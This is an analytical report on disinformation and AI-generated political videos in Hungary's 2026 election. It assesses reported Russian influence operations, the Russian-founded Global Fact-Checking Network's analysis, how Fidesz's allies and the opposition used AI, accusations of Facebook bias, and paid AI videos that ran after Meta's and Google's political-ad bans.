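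**The reported Kremlin plan.** There is less evidence for the most dramatic claims about Russia, and reports of a plan don't show that it was carried out. VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, reported, citing security sources in three European countries, that the Kremlin was applying methods from Moldova to Hungary. According to The Moscow Times (2026), the Financial Times then described the Social Design Agency's plan, which included "information attacks" on Magyar. Veridica writes that the agency "ran" a campaign for Fidesz. But the Gnida Project, which was looking for such activity by the agency in the Hungarian election, noted during the election campaign that nobody had yet reported any.

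The Kremlin and Orbán's government both denied Russian interference in early March, but they were responding to this reported plan. Most of the fakes had not yet appeared, so they were not responding to the evidence about Matryoshka or Storm-1516.

Nobody had connected Orbán's government to these fakes. Fidesz candidates were also warning that Tisza would bring back conscription, but Paternoster reports no evidence that Fidesz was behind the Storm-1516 campaign. The people who made the fakes could have taken the accusation from Fidesz speeches.

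### Was 90% of the disinformation domestic?

After the election, several accounts repeated that at least 90% of the disinformation came from within Hungary. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), for example, attributes the figure to "experts" and cites Euronews. The Euronews article, by Desmarais, names one expert, Szilárd Teczár, the editor-in-chief of Lakmusz. Teczár gave the figure as an estimate and thought the domestic share might be even higher by reach and impact.

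Desmarais's article mentions no count behind the figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could have made one. They would have needed a list of all the false claims in the campaign, a rule for whether a story posted 500 times is one item or 500, and a way to establish where each item came from. Lakmusz mostly checks Hungarian politicians and media, so it would naturally come across more domestic falsehoods than foreign ones.

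Still, Teczár is probably right about the balance between Russian and domestic campaigns. Even assuming no overlap in their audiences, the reported Facebook ads for the stories about Iványi, Ruszin-Szendi, conscription and the coup reached fewer than 300,000 people in total. NEM's ads for the "Tisza Santa" alone reached more than six times as many accounts. EDMO also considered the Russian campaigns limited compared with domestic ones, and noted that the stories about Iványi and Ruszin-Szendi never reached the mainstream media. State television carried Fidesz's claims every day. Botond Feledy told Lakmusz that Moscow badly wanted Orbán to stay in power but was not behind every disinformation campaign, partly because domestic actors were already doing much of the work.

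Public warnings may also have limited the effect of the Russian fakes. In Lakmusz's *Experts’ takeaways from the Hungarian election* (2026), Ágnes Urbán, the director of Mérték, credits experts and journalists who described the likely methods in advance. This is plausible, but many of the fakes were also in English and on the wrong platform, which is a more obvious explanation and hard to separate from the effect of the warnings.

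Foreign and domestic disinformation are also harder to separate than a percentage suggests. In August 2025, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, claimed that the European Commission wanted to replace Orbán with Magyar, and Hungary's state news agency, MTI, passed this on without criticism or context. Most Hungarians who heard the claim would have heard it from Hungarian media. About a month later, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman used an article from the pro-government Hungarian site Pesti Srácok to attack Zelensky, according to Telex's *Disinformation campaigns targeting Hungarian opposition could be prelude to more intense Russian activity* (2026).

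Ripost's AI picture of the Ukrainian cash van is a similar case. It was Hungarian, but Veridica cites fact-checkers who found that many accounts promoting it had Romanian or Moldovan names and seemed to be left over from earlier Russian operations. Those names don't match the ones Lakmusz had noticed, so it remains unclear who ran the accounts.

Péter Krekó, the director of Political Capital, saw the same problem in coordinated posts on TikTok and Facebook. He told Reuters that many seemed to be "Russian content that is just translated", according to ARY News' *Coordinated Telegram posts push pro-Orban narratives on eve of Hungary vote*. A Hungarian who translates a Russian post could count as either a foreign or a domestic source. The unknown operators of the anonymous TikTok accounts could also count as either. Those accounts posted thousands of videos, so any percentage based on the number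 of posts would depend heavily on who ran them.

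## What did the Global Fact-Checking Network report, and how reliable is it?

On 16 April 2026, four days after the election, the Russian state news agency TASS summarised an analysis by the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN), which TASS had helped to found. The network accurately described two fakes about Péter Magyar. But TASS's summary does not mention the evidence of Russian involvement in one of them, or any of the AI videos that Fidesz and its allies published.

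According to TASS's *Analysis shows active use of AI-generated content for voter manipulation in Hungary* (2026), the network found widespread use of AI, copying of trusted media brands and distortion of statistics. It said that "both candidates", meaning Orbán and Magyar, were targets, along with various groups of voters. TASS reported three examples:

- **The "senile grandpa" video.** This was the fake Euronews report that attributed invented remarks about Donald Trump to Magyar.
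- **The Sky News report.** A fake news item, with stock footage and an AI-generated voice, claimed that Magyar was withdrawing from the election.
- **The Ellenszél videos.** Ellenszél, which the network calls an opposition outlet, released a series about Hungarians voting from abroad. One 15-second clip suggested that they would vote for Fidesz just to get money for church repairs, whatever the state of Hungary's hospitals and schools.

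The full analysis may contain other examples.

### Who runs the network

Russian organisations have openly named the network's founders. TASS and ANO Dialog Regions, a Russian non-profit, signed a memorandum at a Moscow forum on 20 November 2024, according to World Youth Festival's *Dialogue on Fakes 2.0 Forum Presented Concept of International Fact-Checking Association* (2024). An adviser to the head of Russia's state youth agency moderated the session. Global Digital Forum's *Responsible Fact-Checking in the Post-Truth Era* names a third founder, the New Media Workshop. Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova announced the network's website launch in April 2025.

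The network's president, Vladimir Tabak, also runs ANO Dialog and its subsidiary Dialog Regions, as Global Digital Forum's *GFCN Announces the Launch of Free Educational Projects for Fact-Checkers Worldwide* confirms. The Moscow city government set up ANO Dialog in 2019, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action as Part of a U.S. Government Response* (2024). The Treasury sanctioned Tabak and both organisations in September 2024, two months before the memorandum. The EU had already sanctioned ANO Dialog in 2023 for spreading disinformation and running War on Fakes, a pro-Kremlin website that also presented itself as a fact-checker.

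Britain sanctioned ANO Dialog in October 2024 and Tabak in May 2026, a few weeks after the Hungarian analysis appeared. According to the UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026), ANO Dialog takes its tasks from the Russian Presidential Administration and has worked alongside the intelligence services. Britain also sanctioned Timofey Vasiliev, a senior ANO Dialog employee whom the Lithuanian outlet Res Publica lists among the network's managers.

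The Treasury links ANO Dialog to Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for cloning news websites. If this is right, one of the network's founders has helped to make the kind of fake that the network exposed in Hungary. That would not mean ANO Dialog made the Hungarian fakes. Researchers attribute the Trump video to a different operation, Storm-1516, which the British government connects to a Moscow think tank, the Centre for Geopolitical Expertise.

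Governments, rather than courts, impose sanctions, and Britain and the United States had political reasons to act against Russia. The British government also says that some of its analysis relies on open sources and that other information could contradict it. But the most important facts here, who founded the network and who leads it, come from Russian sources and are not in dispute.

Less is known about the network's funding. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Global Fact Checking Network* found no funding disclosure on the network's website. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, cites journalists who found that ANO Dialog spread propaganda with money from the Russian budget. The Russian state probably pays for much of the network's work through its founders, but none of these sources gives an amount.

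### How it differs from the IFCN

The Global Fact-Checking Network's abbreviation, GFCN, differs by one letter from that of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation, founded in 2015. The IFCN had 179 active members when McManagan compared the two networks in *The 'fact check' network waging a war on truth*, an article for the Australian news agency AAP.

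| | GFCN | IFCN |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Organisations and individuals | Legally registered organisations |
| State control of editorial work | No rule against it | Not allowed |
| Funding | No duty to disclose it | Independent members disclose each source of 5% or more |
| Who checks members | The network itself | Independent assessors, using 31 criteria |

IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* allows members to take state money if the state has no influence over what they publish. This distinction is useful in Hungary, where the Fidesz camp dismissed monitors because the EU financed some of their work. Public funding is a reason to scrutinize a fact-checker, but editorial control matters more. The GFCN would have great difficulty showing that it is independent of the Russian state, because a state news agency is one of its founders and the head of ANO Dialog is its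 president.

The Russian network also has high standards on paper. Members who sign the GFCN's *Code of responsible fact-checking* (2024) promise to be objective, explain their methods and correct their mistakes. They also promise to give information about their sources, though the code doesn't specify how much. Rosauro (2025), who studied the network for the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa, is therefore slightly unfair in writing that it sets no criteria for citing sources.

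Applicants to the network must sign its code, complete training and pass a compliance check, according to the Russian Embassy in Nepal's *On the Code of Responsible Fact-Checking*. Sascha-Dominik Dov Bachmann, an Australian information-warfare expert, was therefore also exaggerating when he told McManagan, "You just sign up and push Kremlin lines." But passing the network's own check is weak evidence that a member is independent of the people who run it.

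The network has not kept to its code. *Russia launches fact-checking website which conceals pro-Kremlin narratives* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025) describes an article by Christelle Néant, a French-born propagandist with Russian citizenship. Néant called the seizure of homes in Mariupol, a Ukrainian city under Russian occupation, "legal", without mentioning the occupation or the forced displacement of residents. A note at the bottom presented this as the author's personal position, although under the code fact-checkers should not express personal opinions in their published work.

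### Its record, and its reply to critics

Of 60 items on the network's website by 22 August 2025, Rosauro classed only 19 as fact-checks and 20 as reports on the network's own activities. Seventeen items attacked the European Union, and the 60 items contained at least 95 criticisms of news outlets, fact-checkers and social media platforms. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had examined 39 articles in June and found that at least 15 mainly promoted the network and its members.

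Some of the network's articles were wrong. One, about the Romanian election, claimed that the EU's Eurobarometer survey showed only 22% of Romanians supporting aid to refugees and only 14% backing the EU's actions on Ukraine. DW's *Is Russia's new fact-checking platform credible?* (2025) checked the survey and found that the real figures were significantly higher. The network has therefore distorted election-related statistics itself, one of the things it accused others of doing in Hungary.

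The network denied having ties to the Russian state, according to Odessa Journal's *Russian networks are promoting Kremlin propaganda under the guise of fact-checking*. This is hard to believe because its founders include a state news agency. The network could more plausibly argue that the state helped create it but doesn't decide what it publishes.

In May 2025, the network responded to two critics, the Spanish and Italian fact-checkers Maldita and Facta, with an article asking who was behind "attempts to discredit our project". Maldita had rejected Donald Trump's claim that only 4% of Ukrainians supported Zelensky. The network sided with Trump, arguing that Maldita's source, a telephone poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, was not anonymous, secure or representative. Some doubt about the poll is reasonable because polling during a war is difficult, but that doubt does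 not support the 4% figure, and the network did not offer a better survey.

Alexandre Guerreiro, a Portuguese lawyer and member of the network, gave Rosauro a more thoughtful defence of it. He said that a propagandist starts from an answer and looks for information to support it, while the network starts from a question. He argued that anyone who accuses the network of propaganda should identify the articles and say what is untrue in them.

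That is a fair demand, and DW had met it with the Romanian figures. But meeting it only guards against false statements. An accurate article can still mislead readers by leaving out something important, which is the main problem with the network's account of Hungary.

### Which of the Hungarian claims hold up?

The network's backers are a reason to check the analysis carefully, but they don't make it false.

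| Claim | Example in TASS's summary | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| People used AI widely to manipulate opinion | Three cases | True, though better evidence comes from elsewhere |
| Fakes copied media brands | Euronews and Sky News | Confirmed |
| People distorted statistics | None | Plausible but unsupported |
| Both candidates were targets | Two fakes about Magyar, none about Orbán | Only half supported |
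| Videos set groups of voters against each other | Ellenszél's clips | Plausible, but the evidence of AI is weak |
| Manipulation came from across the political spectrum | One opposition outlet | True, but misleading about the balance |

The first two examples agree closely with checks that Lead Stories had already published. The network dated the registration of the copied Euronews site to 20 March, which matches what Malashenko found. It also reported that Magyar did use a word for "grandpa" about 50 minutes into the speech, but he was talking about social policy. Malashenko had not reported this, so the network's check was more thorough on this point.

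Payne likewise found that the Sky News fake combined real news footage with a false narration. An AI detector rated the whole video 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. Since the footage was real, the score is best read as evidence that the voice was AI-generated, which is also how the network described it.

The case against Ellenszél is less convincing. The network cited symmetrical faces, plastic-looking expressions, the lack of a natural background and a running time of exactly 15 seconds as evidence of AI. These make AI a reasonable guess, but actors, filters and ordinary editing can produce most of them, and many videos made without AI last 15 seconds. TASS gave no date or link for the clip and mentioned no detector test or admission by its makers.

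The network also warned about deepfakes, but none of its three examples is clearly a deepfake. In the two fakes about Magyar, a narrator speaks the false words, and the Ellenszél clip, as TASS describes it, seems to show invented people. Balázs Orbán's pension video would have been a much better example.

The examples also don't show the "high level of technological sophistication" that the network saw in the campaign, because putting a synthetic voice and a stolen logo on existing footage takes little skill.

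Distorted statistics would also have been easy to document. Lakmusz, for instance, had found that Tisza's programme greatly exaggerated some price increases. It is odd that TASS reported no such example, since one would have supported the network's claim that both sides misled voters.

### What the network left out

On 24 March, Paternoster and Batista Cabanas reported that researchers had linked the "senile grandpa" video to Storm-1516. TASS published its summary more than three weeks later and referred to the video's makers only as "the perpetrators".

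The evidence for this attribution is good but falls short of proof, so the network could have had an honest reason for caution. It could still have reported the attribution and explained the doubts. Leaving it out is harder to defend because Russian state bodies founded the network. The same criticism doesn't apply to the Sky News fake, because Payne did not establish who made it either.

Low reach in Hungary doesn't explain why the network gave Russian fakes little attention, though it is a reasonable point about their influence. Two of the network's three examples were English-language videos that few Hungarian voters were likely to see. If it had chosen examples by reach, it would have started with NEM's AI videos.

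TASS's summary omits all of those videos. It also omits the 34 TikTok accounts that NewsGuard found, the roughly 80 pro-government TikTok and Facebook pages that Lakmusz was following, the forged Tisza programme, and the story that the opposition would start a bloody uprising with Ukraine's help. Pro-Orbán media and Russia-aligned channels both promoted that story, according to AFP's *'Hungarian Maidan'*.

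The network did not apply its own standard evenly. It criticised Ellenszél for not labelling its video as AI-generated, but Balázs Orbán's pension video had no label either. The network ended by calling for "equally rigorous scrutiny" of anonymous disinformation and of statements by public officials, a group that included Balázs Orbán.

In Tech Policy Press' *Orbán's Hungary defeat shows disinformation is not a political magic trick* (2026), fact-checkers write that they judge statements from both sides by the same standards. Doing so can still turn up more problems on one side. The network's phrase "across the political spectrum" is literally true, since Tisza's supporters also used AI and TikTok removed some small networks that criticised Fidesz. But TASS's summary names only one culprit, an opposition outlet, and omits that the governing party and its allies published AI videos.

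The phrase is also misleading about the Trump video. A political spectrum consists of a country's own parties and their supporters, so readers would assume that Hungarians opposed to Magyar made the video. That shifts suspicion from a Russian operation to Fidesz and its supporters, although nobody has shown that Fidesz was involved.

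## How did the opposition use AI?

The opposition used AI much less than Fidesz and its allies did. The clearest case is Ellenszél, the outlet that the Global Fact-Checking Network criticised. It supported the small Democratic Coalition (DK), not Tisza. Péter Magyar and Tisza made several false or misleading claims, but these didn't depend on AI. Fidesz's supporters accused Facebook of favouring Magyar and restricting Viktor Orbán's posts, but their evidence is weak.

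### Ellenszél's videos

Ellenszél ("Headwind"), a news site closely linked to DK, posted six AI videos on Facebook between 4 and 7 February 2026. In the videos, somebody asks Hungarians living abroad whether they will vote in the election. They say they will, for Orbán or Fidesz, and every conversation ends in mocking laughter. Demény and colleagues considered the videos highly realistic. By 10 March each had between 141,000 and 330,000 views.

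The videos supported one of DK's main campaign promises. Political Capital quotes the party's billboards as saying that "only DK would take away" the vote from Hungarians beyond the borders. A reasonable argument for this policy is that these voters help choose a government whose taxes and hospitals mostly don't affect them. The videos encouraged resentment of these voters instead of making that argument. Lakmusz found that DK also exaggerated how much the number of registered voters abroad had grown.

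Fidesz won 84% of the postal ballots, so Ellenszél was right about how most of these people would vote. But viewers who mistook the scenes for real street interviews would have believed that Hungarians in Romania or Serbia were laughing at them.

None of the six videos is a deepfake, but there may have been one elsewhere in the campaign. EDMO dates the pro-DK videos to February and March, and links to a Lakmusz article whose headline also mentions a disagreeable "AI-Matolcsy", presumably György Matolcsy, the former central bank governor and a long-time Orbán ally. EDMO doesn't describe that video, so it is hard to tell whether it gave Matolcsy invented words. If it did, DK's supporters did on a small scale what Balázs Orbán did with the pension video.

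DK opposed AI-generated political content and wanted to regulate AI during campaigns, according to Lakmusz's *Circumventing Meta’s ban with AI-generated campaign videos*. The party could reply that Ellenszél made the videos. Fidesz could say the same about NEM, although its ties to NEM were closer. Both parties benefited, and since DK objected to AI in campaigns, it could at least have asked Ellenszél, a friendly outlet, to stop.

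Some other AI videos appeared to support DK and the satirical party MKKP, but both parties disowned the pages that advertised them, so the videos are poor evidence of how the opposition used AI.

### Tisza's use of AI

Tisza seems to have used little AI. D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review for activists who oppose authoritarian governments, says of Magyar's campaign that "not much AI content was used". D-Hub openly celebrated Orbán's defeat, and its wording allows for some AI use. EDMO, drawing on Lakmusz's work, wrote more cautiously before the vote that it had not encountered AI content from opposition parties "in similar volumes".

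Tisza also had less use for AI because it could film the problems it complained about, such as conditions in hospitals. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, and during heat waves he toured hospitals with a thermometer to show how hot the wards were. Fidesz was warning about a future war and a future Tisza government, so it had to invent images of them.

Magyar often answered AI attacks with jokes. D-Hub lists this among its favourite moments of the campaign, under the heading "Memeing the machine", and writes that he turned AI propaganda into his own content. For example, he answered the telephone video, which accused him of taking foreign orders, with a joke about Putin that made the same accusation against Orbán.

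Joking about a fake video works well when the video is obviously artificial, because nobody needs to be told that the call it shows never happened. It would have worked badly against the pension deepfake, where viewers needed to know that Magyar had never said those things, so he announced a criminal complaint instead. Another drawback of joking is that it shows the attack to supporters who might otherwise have missed it.

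### False claims without AI

Fact-checkers found plenty to correct in what Tisza said.

- **Prices.** The party's programme claimed that sour cream had become fifteen times more expensive since 2010. Lakmusz reported the statistics office's explanation that the figures covered different quantities and packaging, so nobody could compare them.
- **Conscription.** Magyar said that it was really Fidesz politicians who wanted to bring back compulsory military service. Some had expressed views on it, but nobody had proposed reinstating it. Lakmusz thought Magyar was probably relying on something Orbán said 25 years earlier, before Hungary abolished conscription.
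- **Emigration.** Magyar liked to say that a large share of Hungarian babies are born abroad because so many people have left. According to Lakmusz, the number is practically impossible to establish, and the statistics include the children of dual citizens who never lived in Hungary.
- **Filipino workers.** Magyar claimed that guest workers were so hungry that they had eaten ducks and goldfish from the zoo, and later moved the story to a lake in Budapest's City Park. The lake's maintainers had noticed no missing animals and had never put goldfish in it.

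The price claim could easily be an honest misreading of a table. The story about the workers is the worst of the four, because it was false and aimed at a vulnerable minority. Police had previously warned that similar rumours could encourage ethnic hatred. The conscription claim is the closest to what Fidesz did, since each party used an old or incomplete quotation to accuse the other of planning a draft. But the Fidesz version also appeared in a government mailing and one of NEM's AI videos.

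Pro-Fidesz media raised another case about a year before the election. Hungarian Conservative's *Opposition Leader Magyar Caught Using Manipulated Video to Smear Orbán over Ukraine* accuses Magyar of posting a doctored video of the prime minister on X, two days after he called for disinformation to be made a crime. The video concerned Orbán's position on Ukraine's EU membership. "Manipulated" can describe ordinary cutting as well as AI, so the case is better classed as an alleged cheapfake than as a deepfake.

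### How the two sides compare

The difference in AI use is very large on every measure available.

| | Fidesz and its allies | Ellenszél | Tisza |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos in Demény and colleagues' study | 11 | 6 | None |
| Total views | About 90 million | 1.0 to 1.8 million | – |
| Paid promotion | All of NEM's videos | None reported | None reported |
| Real people given false words | Yes, including Magyar and von der Leyen | Not in these six | No AI case reported |

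Most of the gap in views comes from NEM's advertised videos. Without them, Fidesz and its politicians had only three to five times as many views as Ellenszél. Ellenszél's most popular video had 330,000 views, more than the Fidesz parliamentary group's video of Magyar smashing a cardboard Orbán.

The number of videos is a less reliable measure, because the researchers may have searched one side's output more thoroughly. Demény and colleagues' selection favoured widely seen videos, which made publishers with an advertising budget more likely to be included. Lakmusz and Political Capital also found many of their cases by searching Facebook's archive of advertisements, which was unlikely to turn up Tisza's AI videos because Magyar didn't buy political ads. TikTok removed some small networks that criticised Fidesz, but researchers have published very little about those networks.

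Lakmusz also decided not to fact-check AI videos that were plainly artificial. As a result, it published fewer critical articles about Fidesz, but it would also have passed over any similar videos by Tisza's supporters.

Still, the monitors probably did not miss a large Tisza campaign. Political Capital and Lakmusz reported on Ellenszél even though both were critical of the government. The many outlets friendly to Fidesz had strong reason to publicise a Tisza deepfake. Even the Global Fact-Checking Network used Ellenszél as its example from the opposition.

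### Did Facebook favour Magyar?

The Fidesz camp argued that Facebook's treatment of the two leaders was the larger unfairness. On 18 March, the commentator Mario Nawfal said on X that Facebook was restricting Orbán's posts, and the pro-government site Mandiner called it "open political interference". Csaba Dömötör, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, accused the European Commission of imposing a "Facebook blockade" to help Magyar, according to XpatLoop's *Facebook Blockade?* (2026). On 29 March, Balázs Orbán said that some users had been unable to like Fidesz content for several days.

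*Pro-Orbán actors accuse Meta of interference in Hungarian elections* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) traced the accusations and found no valid evidence for them. In one, Nawfal alleged that a Tisza politician had called on supporters to report Orbán's posts en masse. Mandiner identified the politician as Dóra Dávid, a member of the European Parliament and former legal adviser at Meta. In a November 2025 video, Dávid did show followers how to report "lying, false, misleading, and hateful posts" from Fidesz and those close to it.

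Nilsson-Julien considers this a legitimate use of Facebook's reporting tools. That view is a little generous, because asking supporters to report only the other side's posts encourages them to report harmless ones too. But reporting a post doesn't remove it. Meta said it had systems to detect coordinated abuse of reporting, and nobody produced an example of an Orbán post that was removed because of these reports.

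In another accusation, Philip Pilkington, a visiting fellow at a college close to Orbán, claimed that a regional Meta official was suppressing the prime minister's posts. The official had expressed support for Ukraine and LGBT rights on Facebook. Pilkington told Nilsson-Julien that the information came from a "senior government source in Budapest" and could give no further details. The official's opinions are a reason to ask questions, but they aren't evidence that the official suppressed any posts.

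MCC Brussels (2026) tried to support the complaint with data. It found that in the last week of March, videos by Orbán and Magyar had almost the same number of views (1.95 million and 2.02 million), but Magyar received about 825,000 interactions, such as likes and comments, and Orbán only 267,000. MCC Brussels argued that content and enthusiasm alone would not usually produce such a large difference.

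These figures are evidence against the claim that Facebook was hiding Orbán's posts, because he should then have had far fewer views. His videos had similar views to Magyar's but fewer reactions, which suggests that people saw both men's videos and liked Magyar's more, or that Magyar's audience was more eager to respond.

The timing also doesn't support the link MCC Brussels drew between the gap and the EU's Rapid Response System, through which fact-checkers and other groups could flag election content to platforms. The Commission activated the system on 16 March, but Lakmusz had already reported around the beginning of the month that Magyar was getting twice as many reactions as Orbán. In the final week of the campaign, Magyar's lead was only about 50%, according to Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*. The counts may not cover the same posts, but they don't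 show Orbán falling further behind as the vote approached.

Political Capital's explanation is that Fidesz's posts were staged and repetitive, while Tisza offered livestreams, longer videos and replies to comments. This is plausible, but it is also what one would expect a critic of Fidesz to say, and it would be hard to test without access to Facebook's ranking system.

Orbán's team had a more technical argument, based on the fact that Orbán used an official Facebook page and Magyar a personal profile. MCC Brussels claimed that Facebook restricts the reach of political pages but not of personal profiles. Meta denied that its algorithms treat the two types of account differently, according to Babel's *Orbanʼs government accuses Facebook of influencing Hungaryʼs parliamentary elections*. Outsiders can't check whether they do, but if profiles had an advantage, it would be odd for a party with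 so many social media specialists to keep using a page for its leader.

MCC Brussels found that 6,509 of 6,607 posts by 106 Fidesz candidates between 26 and 28 March had comments that page administrators could see but ordinary users could not. It saw nothing similar on opposition pages. This deserves an explanation from Meta. However, MCC Brussels did not report what share of comments was hidden, so a post with one hidden comment may have counted the same as a post with hundreds.

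A spam filter built to catch coordinated activity may be the cause. It might flag comments from Fidesz's organised supporters and from fake profiles, and so hide more comments on Fidesz pages, without anyone at Meta intending to help Tisza. Both this explanation and political bias are speculative, and MCC Brussels conceded that its data were not "direct evidence of algorithmic favouritism or external influence".

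Meta told Nilsson-Julien that there were "no restrictions" on the prime minister's accounts and that it had removed none of Orbán's posts. This answers the original accusation but doesn't cover the candidates' comments or the pages of friendly media. Magyar Nemzet's *Facebook Exposed* (2026) reports that on 27 February Meta made the pages of several regional newspapers inaccessible, including Kisalföld's. This is a more concrete grievance than the engagement figures, but Magyar Nemzet doesn't give Meta's reason, so it is unclear whether the papers had broken a rule.

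Fidesz also asked the Commission which Hungarian groups were flagging content and which posts had lost reach as a result. Magyar Nemzet wrote in May that it had received no answer. The request was reasonable, because voters can't judge whether such a system is fair without knowing who uses it or what happens to flagged posts. But a lack of transparency doesn't show that Facebook restricted Orbán.

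Meta had barred László Toroczkai, the leader of Our Homeland, from Facebook. After the vote, he congratulated the platform on "securing its first prime minister in Hungary".

One of Meta's public decisions, its ban on political advertising, clearly hurt Fidesz more than Tisza. Fidesz and its allies had dominated that advertising, and Political Capital's *Miért vallhat kudarcot az államilag támogatott dezinformáció* (2026) concludes that the ban made the online contest more competitive. The ban applied equally to every party, and Fidesz's allies partly got around it with proxy pages and AI videos.

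## How did paid AI videos spread after political ads were banned?

Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025, about half a year before the Hungarian election. Fidesz lost most of its paid advertising as a result, but its allies still ran some ads. NEM kept buying Facebook ads for its AI videos about Péter Magyar, and Meta often recognised the ads as political only after they had run. In one constituency just outside Budapest, four anonymous pages ran another 662 ads for AI videos.

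### Why Google and Meta left

Google and Meta both chose to stop running political ads in the EU before its regulation on political advertising, the TTPA, took full effect on 10 October 2025. The TTPA allows political ads but requires platforms to label them and to disclose the sponsor, the amount paid, the election or issue concerned and how the advertiser chose the audience, according to Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU*. It also restricts targeting and requires people's explicit consent for some uses of their data.

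Google announced its decision first, and Kroeber-Riel (2024) explained it on the company's behalf in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*. She complained that the definition of political advertising was too broad for Google to identify such ads reliably in large numbers. She also said that no reliable data covered all the local, regional and national elections in 27 countries, and that key technical guidance might arrive only months before the rules took effect. Google completed its withdrawal on 22 September 2025.

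Meta followed with its own EU ban on political ads on 6 October. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) called the EU's requirements "unworkable" and objected in particular to the limits on targeting, which it said would make ads less relevant. Politicians could still post for free but could no longer pay Meta to show their posts to more people. TikTok had refused political ads since 2019.

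Google's complaint about the definition is reasonable. The regulation covers ads by or for political actors, and also any ad designed to influence an election or a law, which could include a charity's ad about energy prices. But Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Houdini Ads*, a research brief for Political Capital, that both companies still had to identify political ads after leaving the market in order to refuse them.

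Meta's case is weaker on transparency than on targeting. It had checked the identity of political advertisers, shown who paid and kept a public archive of the ads since 2018. The limits on targeting were a bigger change and affected the kind of personalised advertising from which Meta earns its money.

UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, describes the Hungarian election as one of the first national votes after the two companies banned political ads. There was therefore little evidence from elsewhere on whether they could enforce their bans during a hard-fought campaign.

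### What the ban cost Fidesz

Fidesz and its allies had relied heavily on ads to reach people online. In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz and its politicians spent about €3.4 million on Google's and Meta's platforms, and proxy organisations spent another €3.1 million, according to Political Capital's *The government dominated social media advertising in Hungary again in 2025*. Friendly media added €1.9 million and state institutions €0.8 million. When the bans came, Fidesz already had proxies that paid for a third of the government side's advertising.

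NEM was the most conspicuous of these proxies. Governing-party politicians, influencers and people from pro-government media founded it in late 2024, and by July 2025 it was running Europe's most expensive political campaign on YouTube (Telex, *Hungarian pro-goverment movement conducts Europe's most expensive political ad campaign on YouTube*, 2025). From 15 June until the platforms stopped selling political ads, it spent over €1.5 million on Facebook and YouTube. No other political organisation in the EU spent as much, according to an AFP report in the Daily Tribune (2025).

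Fidesz and its allies spent heavily on ads until the ban. *Fidesz spent crazy amounts of money on Facebook-ads* (Teczár, 2025) reports that Hungarian political advertisers spent €3.4 million in September, over €500,000 more than those in Germany. In the last week of the month, Fidesz spent €200,000 promoting Orbán's page. In 17 EU countries, all political advertisers combined spent less than that in the same week.

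The bans clearly reduced political advertising. Hunyadi and colleagues found that by December most of the big political advertisers had no active ads or ran ads that were much less political. Fidesz tried to make up for the lost advertising with the Fight Club and the Digital Civic Circles, whose members liked and shared its posts, but Political Capital concluded that these groups increased the party's reach only modestly. The groups themselves relied on advertising, and after the ban they ran more than 4,000 ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to join or interact with them.

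Some openly political ads also kept running. Political Capital checked 407 politicians and groups and found 457 political ads on Meta's platforms in the first six weeks of 2026. Almost all of them supported Fidesz. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory reports that 456 came from the Fidesz side, which leaves only one other ad. Lakmusz writes that both Tisza and DK had advertised, so one of these accounts must be slightly off.

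Some Fidesz candidates ran Facebook ads under their own names after the ban. Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) reports that 14 of the party's 106 constituency candidates placed 181 ads in January, of which Meta classed only 19 as political. These counts are not limited to AI videos.

### What NEM bought

The most detailed figures on AI advertising after the ban concern NEM. In *The Houdini Ads*, an article on EDMO's website that updates the December brief, Krekó and Molnár counted 94 NEM ads for nine AI videos between 10 October 2025 and 15 February 2026. Meta eventually classed 89 of the ads as political. By then, NEM had spent at least 56 million forints (about €148,000) on them.

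The real sum was almost certainly higher. Meta publishes spending only for ads it classed as political, so the total leaves out the other five. For the rest it gives ranges, the highest of which is one million forints or more. In December, 21 of the 47 ads with published spending were in that range.

Tisza, the main opposition party, bought some ads before the ban, although Magyar did not. Going by a comparison in Hunyadi and colleagues' brief, the party spent roughly 50 million forints on all its Meta ads in the first nine months of 2025. Even the minimum figure for NEM's spending on AI videos during four months of the ban was higher than that.

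NEM's ads were still cheap for a national campaign. Before the ban, VSquare estimated that 500 billboards and 1,000 smaller street posters would cost at least 107.5 million forints, about twice the known cost of NEM's ads, which was 56 million forints. NEM's four most popular AI videos had about 65 million plays between them. If the 56 million forints had paid only for those four videos, each play would have cost less than one forint, or about a quarter of a euro cent.

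By 26 March, NEM had launched 183 ads since the ban began and spent at least 73 million forints (about €200,000) on them, according to Political Capital figures cited by Liberties. Meta had classed 84% of the ads as political. The number of ads had nearly doubled in less than six weeks, while known spending had grown by only about 30%. Perhaps Meta was stopping ads sooner, before NEM could spend much on them, although the later count may also include ads for other material.

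NEM, the biggest buyer of AI ads, probably bought far less advertising after the ban. It had spent €1.5 million in less than four months before the ban, and its known spending in almost six months afterwards was about €200,000. The second figure is a minimum and covers only Meta's platforms, but the true amount would have to be more than seven times as high to match the earlier total. Liberties writes that the bans "did not reduce online attempts to influence voters", which may be true of all kinds of attempts taken together.

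Meta classed 95% of the 94 ads as political, but often too late. By 4 December it had removed 47 of the 76 ads NEM had launched. Ten of the 47 had run for less than an hour and eighteen for at least a week. NEM advertised one video in 30 versions that differed only in their target audience, and Meta had classed only 21 of them as political. During the week-long campaign for the video in which Ursula von der Leyen gives Magyar driving directions, Meta removed none of the six ads.

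A late decision is still useful to researchers, because Meta then publishes the spending, but it does not help voters who have already seen the ad. Many ads also returned after Meta had taken them down.

Meta told Euronews that its policy prohibited ads about elections and politics in the EU and that it rejected them once it learned of them and confirmed the violation. A researcher interviewed in Euronews' *Orbán's Fidesz bypassing Meta's political advertising rules, researchers warn* (2026) said the company was "getting better" and by April often removed ads within a day.

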